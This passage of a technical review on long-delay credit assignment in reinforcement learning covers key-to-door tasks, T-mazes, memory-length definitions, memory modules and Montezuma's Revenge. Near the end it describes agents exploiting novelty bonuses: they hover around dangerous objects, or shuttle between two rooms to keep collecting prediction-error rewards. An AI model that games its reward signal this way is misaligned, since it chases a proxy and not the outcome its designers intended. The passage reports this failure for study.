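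Finally, an agent that has detected the benefit of the key must still learn to take it. Each update changes the policy slightly, and the agent then needs new episodes from the changed policy. The agent is also learning to gather apples, so its apple total varies with its uneven skill as well as with luck.

### How standard agents fail

In the standard task, Hung and colleagues tested several agents that had no special credit assignment mechanism, and none took the key reliably. These included an agent with an LSTM (long short-term memory, a common type of recurrent network) and two agents with a larger external memory.

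The experiments with modified apples help explain the cause. LSTM agents learned to take the key when the apple variance was low, so the task doesn't require a large external memory. Their performance fell as the variance rose through roughly 25, 100, 196 and 361. Hung and colleagues also tried five learning rates at the highest of these variances, and the one they had been using worked best, so a poor learning rate doesn't explain the decline. The main text gives these agents' discount factor as 1, while the preprint's supplement gives 0.998. Even at 0.998, the door's reward would keep about 40% of its weight across the apple room.

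Another comparison separates the effect of the apple rewards' size from that of their unpredictability. An LSTM agent played versions of the task with worthless apples, with exactly 36 apples worth 5 points each, and with the usual random number of apples. The fixed number of rewarding apples slowed learning, which Hung and colleagues attribute to variance while the agent is still learning to collect them. The random number hurt learning much more, although the delay and the average reward were the same. This is the most direct evidence that key-to-door tests something a plain delay does not.

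The preprint describes the apple variance in the standard task as comparatively low, but the published version omits this. The calculation above gives a variance of 630, well above the highest value in the series. The standard task is therefore a harder test than the series, and the failure of ordinary agents on it fits the trend.

Raposo and colleagues reproduced the failure in a much smaller gridworld. The agent has 15 steps to find the key, 60 steps to gather apples worth 1 point each, and up to 10 steps to open a door worth 5. Their baseline, IMPALA, learns a policy and value estimates from many copies of the environment running in parallel. It learned to gather all the apples but not to take the key consistently.

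The cause may differ between the two experiments. Hung and colleagues computed each update from a whole episode, so the key and the door always entered the same calculation. Raposo and colleagues trained on stretches of 10 to 60 steps, too short to include both taking the key and opening the door. Information about the door had to reach the key through value estimates made in the apple room, where the agent had to remember whether it had the key. They also chose discount factors between 0.8 and 0.99, and even at 0.99 a reward 60 steps away keeps only 55% of its weight. The gridworld result shows that a standard agent can fail on a short key-to-door task, but it doesn't show that distractor noise was the reason.

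### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Later researchers kept the key and the door but changed the rewards, observations and episode length. These changes can let standard agents solve a task they would otherwise fail.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built two gridworld versions of the key-to-door task to show the effect of noise. Both have ten apples and a door worth 1 point. In the low-variance version, each apple is also worth 1 point, so a skilled agent gets almost the same total every time. In the high-variance version, all the apples in an episode are worth the same amount, either 1 point or 10, so the apple room yields 10 points or 100. If the two values are equally likely, the standard deviation of the apple reward is 45 times the reward for the door. The comparison that took 100 episodes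 in Hung and colleagues' task would take about 32,000 here.

A standard actor-critic agent, which combines a policy gradient with learned value estimates, solved the low-variance version perfectly. On the high-variance version, it needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. The slow progress suggests that the data contained the information but noise made it hard to detect.

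In the table, "episodes to detect the key" is the total number of episodes needed for the idealised comparison above, with half in each group and no discounting.

| Version | Pay-off for the key | Standard deviation of apple total | Episodes to detect the key | Result for standard agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hung and colleagues, apples worth 1 | 10 | 5 | 4 | LSTM agent learned to take the key |
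| Hung and colleagues, apples worth 10 or 0 | 10 | 19 | 58 | LSTM agent did worst of the four variance levels |
| Hung and colleagues, standard task | 10 | 25 | 100 | Did not reliably take the key |
| Mesnard and colleagues, low variance | 1 | Near 0 | Very few | Solved |
| Mesnard and colleagues, high variance | 1 | 45 | 32,400 | 80% door-opening after about 3 billion steps |
| Raposo and colleagues | 5 | Not reported | Unknown | Gathered apples, did not reliably take the key |

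Within each research group's experiments, the standard agents did worse as the number of episodes rose, so a door-opening rate means little without the size of the door's reward and the variance of the distractors. The number of episodes doesn't predict training time across groups, because a first-person maze is harder to see and navigate than a gridworld.

Changing what the agent observes also changes what the task tests. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the agent can see whether it is holding the key. The value function can then give the apple room different values with and without the key, so TD learning can carry credit back to the key even if the agent has no memory. A good result on this version is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can combine memory with credit assignment.

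*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a key-to-door task with an empty middle room. With no distractor rewards, Var(A) is zero and the apple term disappears from the signal-to-noise formula. This leaves only a delay between the key and the door, so success on this version is not evidence that a method can handle distractor rewards.

A simplified linear version was still in use in November 2026. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) took the task's settings from Meulemans and colleagues (2023). The agent moves through 43 steps that contain a key, distractor rewards of random value, a door and a final treasure. To get the treasure, it must take the key and later open the door. It can decline the distractor rewards, so its choices affect how much noise they add.

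PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy, collected the treasure 98.1% of the time after about two million steps, or 46,500 episodes. Kim and colleagues' method, which separates the effects of actions from luck, reached 98.2%. The task isn't trivial, since two other methods designed to reduce the noise from luck reached only 40% and 13%. But a standard method can now match a specialised one on it, so a high score on the linear version isn't evidence of better credit assignment than PPO's. PPO's success also doesn't mean that it would solve the original maze, which has ten times as many steps between the key and the door.

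### Keys that only limit a loss

In the tasks so far, the right early action leads to a positive reward. Hung and colleagues also made a variant, Two Negative Keys, in which every outcome of the last phase is a penalty. The first room has a red key and a blue key in different corners, placed at random, and the agent can take only one. After the usual apple phase, the agent loses 1 point if it goes through the door with the red key, 10 points if it goes through with the blue key, and 20 points if it doesn't get through.

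Even the best choice ends in a negative reward, so a method that traces back only positive rewards would find none after the apples. The agent has to credit the red key with avoiding a larger loss. This requires comparing the outcome with what usually happens, a comparison that a baseline provides in a policy gradient method.

The variant also tests two distinctions, one harder to detect than the other. Taking the red key earns 19 points more than taking no key, and with the standard apple variance of 630, it takes about 14 episodes of each kind to detect that difference. Red earns only 9 points more than blue, which takes about 62 episodes of each kind to detect. An agent could therefore learn to take a key well before it learned which one to take. Hung and colleagues' agent with a special credit assignment mechanism learned to take the red key and lost only about 1 point on average in the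 last phase.

Raposo and colleagues built a similar gridworld variant, with penalties of 1 and 2 points for the two keys and 5 for not opening the door. In another variant, opening the door gives no reward, but the agent loses a point for every step in the last phase. The key is valuable only because it lets the agent open the door, which ends the episode and stops the penalties. Their specialised agent solved both variants.

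## How can a test tell a credit failure from a memory failure?

An agent that walks past the key may have failed to connect it with the reward behind the door. Or it may have lost track of whether it was holding the key, so that its value estimates in the apple room were the same with or without it. The score doesn't distinguish these failures. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) tried to separate them by defining one length for memory and another for credit assignment, and building two mazes that differ in only one of these lengths.

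### Memory length and credit assignment length

Memory length measures how far back an agent's observations matter for predicting what happens next. Let h₁:ₜ be everything the agent has observed and done up to step t, and let hₜ₋ₙ₊₁:ₜ be the part that begins with the nth most recent observation. The *reward memory length* is the smallest n for which

E[rₜ | h₁:ₜ, aₜ] = E[rₜ | hₜ₋ₙ₊₁:ₜ, aₜ]

at every step and for every history and action. In words, the last n observations predict the next reward as well as the whole history does. The *transition memory length* is the corresponding number for predicting the next observation. The memory length of the task, m, is the larger of the two.

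Ni and colleagues prove that an optimal policy never has to look back further than m steps, as long as we pick the optimal policy that needs the least memory. The same limit applies to its value estimates:

memory the policy needs ≤ memory its value estimates need ≤ m

This is useful because m follows fairly directly from the rules of a task. The policy may need far less memory than m, however. In Repeat First, a test from the POPGym memory benchmark, the agent earns rewards by repeating the episode's first observation, so the reward memory length is the whole episode, up to 831 steps. But an agent that has answered correctly once can copy its previous action, which takes a memory of only two steps. Key-to-door has a similar gap, since only the value estimates require memory going back to the key.

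Credit assignment length looks forward from a decision. Let Gₙ(h, a) be the expected sum of the next n rewards if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows its policy π. The length for that history is

c(h; π) = the smallest n for which Gₙ(h, a*) > Gₙ(h, a′) for every a′

where a* is an action with the highest expected return and a′ is any action with a lower one. The length of a policy is the largest c(h; π) among the histories it can produce, and the length of a task is the smallest such number among its optimal policies. A single decision with late consequences is therefore enough to give the whole task a long credit assignment length.

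In the ten-decision corridor with a fork at the start, going up earns no more than going down until the tenth reward, so the credit assignment length is 10. The memory length is 1 because the agent always sees which corridor it is in. In terms of TD learning, Ni and colleagues describe the credit assignment length as the number of one-step updates, running backwards from the reward, needed before the best action has the highest estimated value.

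### The passive and active T-mazes

A T-maze is a corridor with a junction at the far end, where the agent turns towards one of two goals. In Ni and colleagues' passive version, the agent starts on a square that shows which goal holds the reward and never sees this cue again. An episode lasts T steps. The agent needs T − 1 steps to reach the junction and the last to enter a goal, where it earns 1 if it chose correctly. It loses 1/(T − 1) at every corridor step that leaves it behind the pace needed to reach the junction on time.

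An agent without memory can run to the junction and guess, for an average return of 0.5. An agent that remembers the cue earns 1. The memory length is T, since the last reward depends on the first observation. The credit assignment length is only 1, because a wrong step in the corridor brings a penalty at once and the turn at the junction comes immediately before the reward.

In the active version, the cue is one step to the left of the start, away from the goals. The penalty schedule allows for the detour, so the agent incurs no penalty whether it steps left first or heads straight for the junction. If it turns correctly with probability p after seeing the cue, the detour raises its expected return by p − ½, all of it through the final reward. The memory length is still T, but the credit assignment length is now also T.

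The penalties lead the agent to the junction before it has learned which way to turn, so exploration is not the main obstacle. But in the passive maze, an agent that loses one step can't reach a goal in time, so random exploratory actions would ruin almost every long episode. Ni and colleagues therefore lowered the chance of a random action to 1/T per step over the course of training. At that rate, about 37% of episodes contain no random action, however long the corridor.

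### Where the transformer failed

The experiment compared an LSTM with a transformer in otherwise similar agents. A transformer is a neural network that can refer directly to any earlier step in its input, which here covered the whole episode. In the mazes, both learned with a variant of DQN. Each result averages ten training runs with different random seeds.

The transformer solved the passive maze at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to do worse at 250 steps and fell below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. In the active maze, both networks failed once the length reached 250, and both struggled at that length in a key-to-door gridworld. The transformer did better than the LSTM at around 100 steps. Adding layers helped the transformer at lengths of up to 100 in the active maze and 120 in key-to-door, but not beyond those lengths. Four layers did no better than two.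 Extra layers made little difference to the LSTM.

The passive and active mazes share a corridor, a pair of goals and a memory length, and the agents used the same learning algorithm in both. The transformer had used a cue from 1,500 steps earlier in the passive maze, so its failure at 250 steps in the active maze is unlikely to come from a lack of memory capacity. Its return was above zero and only the final reward is positive, so it could also reach the goals. It most likely failed because it did not learn to fetch the cue. The comparison is less informative for the LSTM, which had trouble with the passive maze at the same length, so forgetting alone could explain its failure in the active one.

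The transformer's uneven results are easier to understand if we separate two uses of "credit assignment". *Memo* (2025), which describes a memory-efficient transformer agent, uses it for the training signal that reaches an earlier memory from a later step. In a recurrent network, an error at the junction has to pass back through every memory update before it can improve how the network stored the cue. A transformer gives that error a direct path to the first step, which helps the agent use a cue it has seen. The second use concerns how TD learning credits an *action*, and the transformer does not shorten that path. In the active maze at length 250, the benefit of looking has to pass through nearly 250 value estimates.

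Discounting probably contributed to the failure. Ni and colleagues define the mazes without discounting but trained their agents with γ = 0.99. For an agent that always uses the cue correctly, the detour then adds ½ · 0.99ᵀ⁻¹ to the discounted return, or 0.18 at 100 steps, 0.04 at 250 and 0.003 at 500. Stepping left remains the better action at every length, but at 250 steps a small estimation error can outweigh its advantage. The effective horizon of 100 steps is also close to the lengths at which extra layers stopped helping. This would still be a credit assignment failure, but a higher discount factor might fix part of it without a new architecture.

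The passive maze is also a weaker check on memory than its length suggests. For an agent that uses the cue well, a given place in the passive corridor has the same value whichever goal the cue showed, so its value estimates need not depend on the cue until the junction. In the active corridor, the estimates must be different at every step for an agent that has seen the cue, whose undiscounted value is 1, and one that hasn't, whose value is ½. Otherwise the detour gets no credit. The transformer's success in the passive maze proves that it can retrieve a cue when a choice depends on it, but doesn't show whether its value estimates can continue to reflect one for 250 steps.

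### What other tasks require

Ni and colleagues estimated both lengths by hand for about 30 tasks, including their own. They found that many tasks designed to test one ability also require the other, and that a long episode doesn't guarantee a long dependency. One memory gridworld runs for up to 1,445 steps, but an optimal policy needs at most 51 of them to look at the cue and reach the goal.

The table gives their estimates for the main tasks in this field, where T is the number of steps in the episode. The entries for the discounting chain and Latent Information Acquisition come from applying the same definitions to the rules of those tasks.

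| Task | What the agent must do | Memory length | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-maze | Use a cue shown at the start | T | 1 |
| Active T-maze | Step away from the goals to see the cue, then use it | T | T |
| Bakker's T-maze, 2001 | Use a cue shown at the start, with no penalty for turning back | T | Close to T |
| Passive Visual Match | Match a colour shown at the start | T | At most 18 |
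| Active Visual Match | Find the colour, then match it | T | T |
| Memory length | Repeat a signal shown at the start | T | 1 |
| Umbrella length | Make one early choice that decides the last reward | 1 | T |
| Discounting chain | Choose the route with the largest reward | 1 | 1 to 100 |
| Key-to-door | Take a key that later opens a door | T (short for the policy) | T |
| Latent Information Acquisition | Test objects, then collect the good ones | Most of the episode | Most of the episode |

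Small changes to the rules can move a T-maze from one category to another, so results from different T-mazes are not necessarily comparable. Bakker's maze is almost the same as the passive one, but it doesn't penalize an agent for turning back in the corridor. A good early step therefore makes no difference to the reward until much later, and the credit assignment length is close to T. *ELMUR* (2025) cites Ni and colleagues' T-maze but describes a version with a reward only at the correct goal, which has the same effect for an agent that learns from rewards. In *Memo*'s T-maze, the agent can only move forward until it reaches the end, so the credit assignment length is 1 even in a corridor of 10,000 steps.

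The umbrella and discounting tests come from Osband and colleagues' diagnostic suite. In the umbrella test, the agent sees a forecast and decides on its first step whether to take an umbrella. Its later actions have no effect, and it receives a random reward of +1 or −1 after each of them. On the last step, it receives +1 if its choice suited the forecast and −1 otherwise. The agent needs no memory because it can always see the forecast and whether it has the umbrella. Its first choice affects only the last reward, which can come 100 steps later.

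A longer umbrella episode also contains more random rewards, so the delay and the noise increase together. By the two-standard-error comparison used above for key-to-door, an agent needs about 36 episodes with a given forecast to detect the value of the right choice at a length of 10, and about 400 at a length of 100. A decline in performance with length could therefore come from the delay or the noise.

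The discounting chain has no such noise. The agent's first action commits it to one of five routes, which pay a reward of 1 at step 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100. One route pays 1.1 instead, and the agent has to find out which. If the bonus is on the longest route, the agent will prefer that route to an immediate reward of 1 only if

1.1 · γ⁹⁹ > 1

which requires γ to be above about 0.999. With γ = 0.99, even an agent with perfect value estimates finds the bonus at step 1, 3 or 10 but passes it up at step 30 or 100. The pattern of errors points directly to the discount factor.

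Credit assignment length is defined using discounted rewards, so any reported length depends on the discount factor. In the chain with the bonus at step 100, the length is 100 without discounting. At γ = 0.99, the immediate reward becomes the best choice and the length falls to 1.

In Osband and colleagues' experiments on the suite, DQN did quite well on the credit assignment tests. The recurrent agent was the only one to beat random play on the memory tests, but it typically did worse than DQN on everything else. The two groups of tests evidently measure different things, although these agents also differ in how they learn. The suite's own summary obscures the distinction by listing the memory tests under credit assignment.

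Credit assignment length also leaves out much of what makes a task hard. Ni and colleagues note that it does not reflect random variation in the rewards along the way. Mesnard and colleagues' two key-to-door gridworlds have the same credit assignment length, yet a standard agent solved one and needed billions of steps on the other. Credit assignment length does not reflect the size of the signal either. A wrong step in the 1,500-step passive maze lowers the reward by less than a thousandth of a point, but because that penalty is immediate, the length is still 1. Memory length does not measure how much information the agent has to remember or how noisy its observations are.

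### Information that the agent has to go and get

Hung and colleagues divide their delayed tasks into two types. In causation tasks, such as key-to-door, the environment preserves the result of the early action, while in information acquisition tasks, only the agent's memory does. In Active Visual Match, for example, finding the coloured square doesn't help an agent that then forgets it.

The two visual match tasks can be compared in the same way as the T-mazes. On the passive task, Hung and colleagues' memory agent needed roughly the same number of training episodes whether the interruption lasted 0, 15, 30, 45 or 60 seconds. On the active task, the agent learned to look for the square when the apples were worth nothing and the discount factor was close to 1. It learned more slowly when each apple was worth 1 point, and failed when each was worth the standard 5 points. The delay was 30 seconds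 in all three cases, so the failure can't be due to the delay alone.

A single task can also separate the two abilities if the experimenter divides the episodes by what the agent saw. With γ = 0.96, the memory agent scored only slightly above chance on Active Visual Match. Hung and colleagues found that it chose the right colour when it had happened to see the square, so its memory worked but it had not learned to search for the square.

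Latent Information Acquisition extends this to several pieces of information. The agent starts in a room with three objects, whose colours and textures vary between episodes. When it touches an object, the object disappears and a green or red swatch appears on the screen, with no reward. After gathering apples for 30 seconds, the agent encounters the objects again. It now gets a reward for touching those that showed green and a penalty for touching those that showed red.

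Suppose the reward and the penalty are equal in size and each object is equally likely to be green or red. An agent that tests nothing earns zero on average from each object it collects. Testing an object adds half a reward on average, because the agent can then take the object if it is good and leave it if it is bad. Only an agent that already uses the swatches gets this benefit. Early in training, the agent has little reason to test objects because it can't yet use the results, and it gets little practice using them because it seldom tests anything. Passive tasks avoid this circular problem by giving the agent the information in every episode.

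Agents without a special credit mechanism touched about one object on average, by accident, as they headed for their usual corner. An agent with Hung and colleagues' mechanism swept through the six places where objects could appear and usually touched all three objects. The number of objects touched is useful because it measures whether the agent learned to gather information, separately from how well it used that information later.

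### A memory module that solves key-to-door

If the failures at 250 steps were purely failures of credit assignment, a better memory should not fix them. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, tested this on key-to-door and Passive Visual Match. They used Ni and colleagues' code and learning algorithm and changed only the memory module. Their module stores information in a matrix M, which it updates at each step by

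Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ ⊙ Cₜ + Uₜ

where Uₜ is new information and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The entries of Cₜ lie between 0 and 2 and depend on the current input. An entry below 1 weakens a stored value, and an entry above 1 strengthens it.

Multiplying a stored value by 0.95 at every step would leave almost nothing of it after 500 steps, and multiplying it by 1.05 would make it enormous. Le and colleagues therefore designed Cₜ so that the product of its entries over time stays close to 1 on average. Their proof assumes that the steps are independent of each other, which they acknowledge is often untrue in reinforcement learning. The module picks some of its parameters at random at every step to weaken the dependence between steps.

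The new module solved Passive Visual Match perfectly with 250 or 500 steps in the middle phase. The next best of six alternatives succeeded 77% of the time at 250 steps and 25% at 500. In key-to-door, the new module reached a high success rate while the others, including a transformer, learned nothing meaningful. These results come from three training runs per module.

The result weakens key-to-door as evidence of a pure credit failure. The task has a memory length of T as well as a credit assignment length of T. A memory that keeps track of the key among the apples may be all that ordinary TD learning needs to carry the credit back. The agents that failed to assign credit may therefore have failed because of their memory.

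The comparison between the T-mazes is less affected, because the transformer had already shown a long memory in the passive version. Le and colleagues tested neither maze. If their module solved the active maze at 250 steps with the same learning algorithm and discount factor, that would suggest that the transformer's value estimates no longer depended on whether the agent had looked. If the module solved only the passive maze, the case for a credit failure would be stronger.

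Later results suggest that Stable Hadamard Memory isn't a better memory for every task. The Endless T-Maze, from *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), joins several corridors in a row. Each begins with a new cue that makes the old one useless, so the agent has to overwrite its memory as well as preserve it. *ALER* (2026) tested several memory modules on a version with corridors of 2 to 5 steps. Stable Hadamard Memory succeeded 55% of the time on average with one corridor and 4% of the time with three. An ordinary LSTM trained with PPO succeeded every time in both cases. The module was trained with a different learning algorithm from the one Le and colleagues used, so its success may depend on the combination of module and algorithm.

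*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) removes the credit assignment problem by training agents in a T-maze to copy an expert. The expert supplies the right action, so the agent never has to work out which action earned a reward. If it fails to remember the cue to the end of the corridor, that is a memory failure rather than a credit failure. Learning still became harder as the corridor grew longer and the cue contained more information, though less regularly than in another of the paper's tasks.

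*Decision Titan* (2026) uses a maze that requires memory beyond the network's input window. The cue comes six steps before the choice, but the window holds only five steps. A standard Decision Transformer failed, while a version with an added long-term memory succeeded. Ni and colleagues' transformer always had the whole episode in its window, so its 1,500-step result measures how well it finds a cue in a complete record, and doesn't test the selection of what to keep that limited storage would also require.

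Deciding what to store in memory can become a credit assignment problem. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) trains agents to manage a small memory in both passive and active T-mazes. In the passive maze, an agent that learned what to keep soon matched the returns of one whose window was long enough to include the cue. If an agent learns from rewards which observations to store, storing the cue is an action with a delayed reward, even when the agent didn't have to do anything to see the cue. A task with a credit assignment length of 1 under the original rules can then have a much longer one.

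### How to measure success

Total return can rise without any progress on the delayed reward. In Ni and colleagues' gridworld version of Passive Visual Match, the transformer earned much higher returns than the LSTM at lengths of 750 and 1,000 because it gathered more apples. Yet it chose the right colour close to one time in three, a rate that an agent without memory can achieve. A useful report gives success on the delayed reward separately, along with how often the agent took the key or looked at the cue.

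Lengthening the delay across a series of tests isolates its effect only if the distractor rewards stay the same. In Ni and colleagues' visual match task, longer episodes contained more apples, which were the distractor rewards, so the final reward became a smaller part of the total as the delay grew. A second series can vary the noise at a fixed delay, as Hung and colleagues did in the key-to-door task.

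Averages over training runs can hide large differences between them. The 55% success rate of Stable Hadamard Memory in the single-corridor maze has a standard error of 0.23 over five runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.51. Five numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.55, so the runs must have ended mostly near complete success or complete failure. Failed runs can also be left out, as in Ni and colleagues' plots for Passive Visual Match, which omit the roughly 30% of LSTM runs that broke down numerically at a length of 1,000. Reporting the result for every seed, with breakdowns counted as failures, would make both problems visible.

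Good performance is still only indirect evidence that an agent credits the right action. In a small task, the experimenter can work out the correct credit and compare it with the agent's estimate. For example, in the active T-maze at 250 steps with γ = 0.99, an agent that uses the cue perfectly should estimate the value of stepping left to be about 0.04 higher than that of stepping right. If the estimates are equal, credit has not reached the first step. Hung and colleagues made a looser check in key-to-door by measuring which parts of the image most affected the predicted value in the first room, and the key stood out. This shows that the prediction was sensitive to the key, but not how much credit the agent gave to picking it up.

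When the correct credit is unknown, an experimenter can estimate it by intervening in the task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language-model training, finds no standard benchmark for this and proposes tests that return to a saved point in a task, change one decision and run many continuations. The estimated difference in outcome should come with an uncertainty interval and a measure of how much runs vary when nothing is changed. *HiMPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that write their own memories, removing a relevant fact from memory and checking whether the step that should have stored it gets the blame. It also corrupts an external tool's output, in which case an accurate memory should receive little blame.

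Interventions can miss a real cause if the agent has a backup. *MemCredit* (2026), which studies the memories of web-browsing agents, points out that when two memories contain the same necessary fact, removing just one may change nothing. Both seem worthless, even though the agent would fail if both were removed. *MemCredit* therefore measures the effect of adding a memory to many different subsets of the others, including some that lack the duplicate.

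## Is Montezuma's Revenge a test of credit assignment?

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari platform game in which the player guides an explorer through underground rooms full of traps, collecting keys and treasure. Random play in this game produces almost no successes for an agent to learn from, whereas it produces some in Skiing and key-to-door tasks.

Researchers classify Montezuma's Revenge differently. Badia and colleagues, who treat Skiing as the standard example of credit assignment, list it under hard exploration because an agent may need hundreds of actions to find a positive reward. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) attributes its difficulty to both sparse rewards and long-term credit assignment. The evidence suggests that exploration is the main obstacle for the first several thousand points. To finish the first level, the player must also save keys for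 doors much later in the level, which is partly a credit assignment problem.

### The first room

The game begins on a platform near the top of a room that contains a key. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, divide the route to the key into five parts. The player climbs down a ladder, gets down a rope, climbs down a second ladder, jumps over a moving skull and climbs up a third ladder. The chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of completing each part:

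p(key) = p(ladder 1) · p(rope) · p(ladder 2) · p(skull) · p(ladder 3)

If random play completed each of the route's five parts one time in ten, it would complete the whole route one time in 100,000. Salimans and Chen report that random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps.

The key is worth 100 points. The player must then go back and open one of two doors, which earns another 300, according to *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

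The delay before the first reward is fairly short. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) puts the route to the key at about 70 decisions. With γ = 0.99, a reward 70 decisions away keeps 49% of its weight, and there are no distractor rewards on the way. An agent that often reached the key would face an easier credit assignment problem than in the original key-to-door maze.

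Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) nevertheless caution in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that early agents' trouble with this room is "not necessarily a failure of exploration", since even random play sometimes finds the key. At one key per half a million decisions, a standard training run of 200 million frames (50 million decisions) would contain about 100 successes. But agents such as DQN learn from a buffer of recent experience, and a buffer of a million decisions would hold only about two successes. That gives TD learning very few examples for propagating the reward back 70 steps. Better credit assignment might help an agent learn more from each success, but successes are scarce because exploration is hard.

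### Scores without an exploration method

DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames. In Lintunen and Machado's comparison, its successors Rainbow and IQN also had median scores of 0 after the same amount of play.

Training for much longer helps. Burda and colleagues' PPO agent averaged 2,497 points without an exploration bonus, in experiments that typically ran for about two billion frames. Runs of the same agent can differ widely in this game, which Burda and colleagues attribute to discrete choices such as whether to leave the first room by the left or the right.

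### Paying agents for novelty

A novelty bonus is an extra reward that the agent generates and adds to the game's reward. The simplest version counts the agent's visits to each state and shrinks the bonus with each visit, for example to 1/√N after N visits. Plain counting doesn't work on screen images, because almost every image is new in some detail.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with an estimate called a pseudo-count. A model assigns each image a probability ρ, which rises to ρ′ after the model trains on that image once more. If the agent had seen an image N times in n steps, we would expect ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these equations for N gives

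N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A familiar image hardly changes the model, so ρ′ is close to ρ and N is large. After 50 million frames, a DQN agent with this bonus had seen 15 rooms, while one without it had seen two. Burda and colleagues report a best return of 6,600 for the agent with the bonus.

Their own method, random network distillation (RND), needs no counts. It uses a neural network f with fixed random weights and trains a second network, f̂, to predict its output. The bonus for an image x is the prediction error:

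bonus(x) = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

The second network predicts well on images like those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that an image is new. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained the second network mostly on zeros, and its error on another digit fell as they added examples of that digit.

The RND agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without the bonus and 4,753 for the human baseline. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level.

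Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, without the game's rewards. These agents still found more than half of the rooms, and in the best setting four of five runs reached a best return of 6,700. They picked up keys and opened doors because this led to unfamiliar rooms. An agent can therefore score several thousand points without learning from the game's rewards, which is strong evidence that exploration was the main obstacle up to that score.

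The evidence is partly confounded, because a novelty bonus also shortens the delay between actions and reward. An agent that receives a bonus for each new part of a route no longer has to connect its first steps with a key 70 decisions away. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier credit assignment.

### When the bonus becomes the goal

The agent learns to maximise the sum of the game's reward and the novelty bonus, whether or not novelty helps it score. In theory the bonus fades as the agent's surroundings become familiar, but it can last long enough to shape the agent's behaviour.

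Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that these dangerous situations are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the exploration bonus high.

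A different bonus, which Burda and colleagues gave an agent for errors in predicting its *next* observation, led to a worse failure. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and averaged only 400 points. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random, a standard test condition called sticky actions, so near the boundary between the rooms the agent couldn't know whether one more step would take it across. The prediction error never went away, so the agent kept getting the bonus.

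This is a real case of the "noisy TV" problem, a thought experiment in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors stays in front of a screen of random static. RND largely avoids the problem because its target is a deterministic function of the current image.

Agents trained on the bonus alone did not earn consistently high returns, because they had no incentive to repeat a rewarding action once it was familiar.

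### Search first, learn later

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that agents using earlier exploration methods could lose track of a promising area (detachment) or fail to get back to one because their exploratory actions disrupted the journey (derailment). Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached and a route to each.

To build the archive, Go-Explore shrinks each screen image to a coarse greyscale picture and treats images with the same picture as one *cell*. It then repeats a simple cycle:

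1. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it by restoring a saved state of the emulator.
3. Take random actions for up to 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new cells, and replace a stored route if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

The search phase has no policy or value estimates, so it doesn't have to learn which actions caused a reward. It keeps the best route to each cell. Even so, it found routes that scored 24,758 points on average. A second phase used these routes to train a neural network to handle sticky actions, and the network averaged 43,791 points, compared with the previous best of 11,618 under the same conditions.

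Ecoffet and colleagues then defined cells by the explorer's level, room, position and keys instead of by the image. The trained agents averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human record of 1.2 million. A third version used a trained policy to return to cells instead of restoring saved states. It averaged 97,728 points, so Go-Explore's success doesn't depend entirely on restoring saved states.

### Keys that the player must save

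The keys are the main reason to consider Montezuma's Revenge a test of credit assignment. Burda and colleagues explain that the first level has four keys and six doors. Each key can open any door but works only once. The last room lies behind two locked doors, so the player must leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. Lintunen and Machado add that the player needs at least three of the keys and must visit at least 15 rooms.

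Discounting can make it optimal to waste a key. Suppose that an easy door pays 300 points now, while saving the key leads to a reward of X points 1,000 decisions later. Saving is better only if

γ¹⁰⁰⁰ · X > 300

X would have to be about seven million points with γ = 0.99, but only about 816 with γ = 0.999. These figures assume a delay of 1,000 decisions, but the problem is the same as in the corridor with a small reward at the wrong entrance.

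Memory also matters, because the screen shows how many keys the player has but not how many the player has used or which doors are open.

Saving keys is also an exploration problem, as Burda and colleagues describe it. An agent has to save two keys and reach the last doors at least once before it has any reward to trace back to saving them. Their RND agent did this only rarely.

Some search methods avoid the problem because their designers decided in advance that keys are valuable. When Go-Explore uses cells based on keys and position, it gives a bonus of 1 to the cell with the most keys at each location. A cell with unexplored neighbours on both sides gets only 0.2. The more recent *TopoExplore* (2026) uses a similar term for states with more keys. Scores from these methods are therefore weak evidence that an agent can learn to save keys from reward alone.

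Few experiments have measured the credit assignment part of the game, and the results are mixed:

- **A longer horizon seems to help.** Burda and colleagues raised the discount factor for the game's rewards from 0.99 to 0.999 and kept the one for the bonus at 0.99. Performance improved greatly. However, they later found a large discrepancy when they reran the best setting with more random seeds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.
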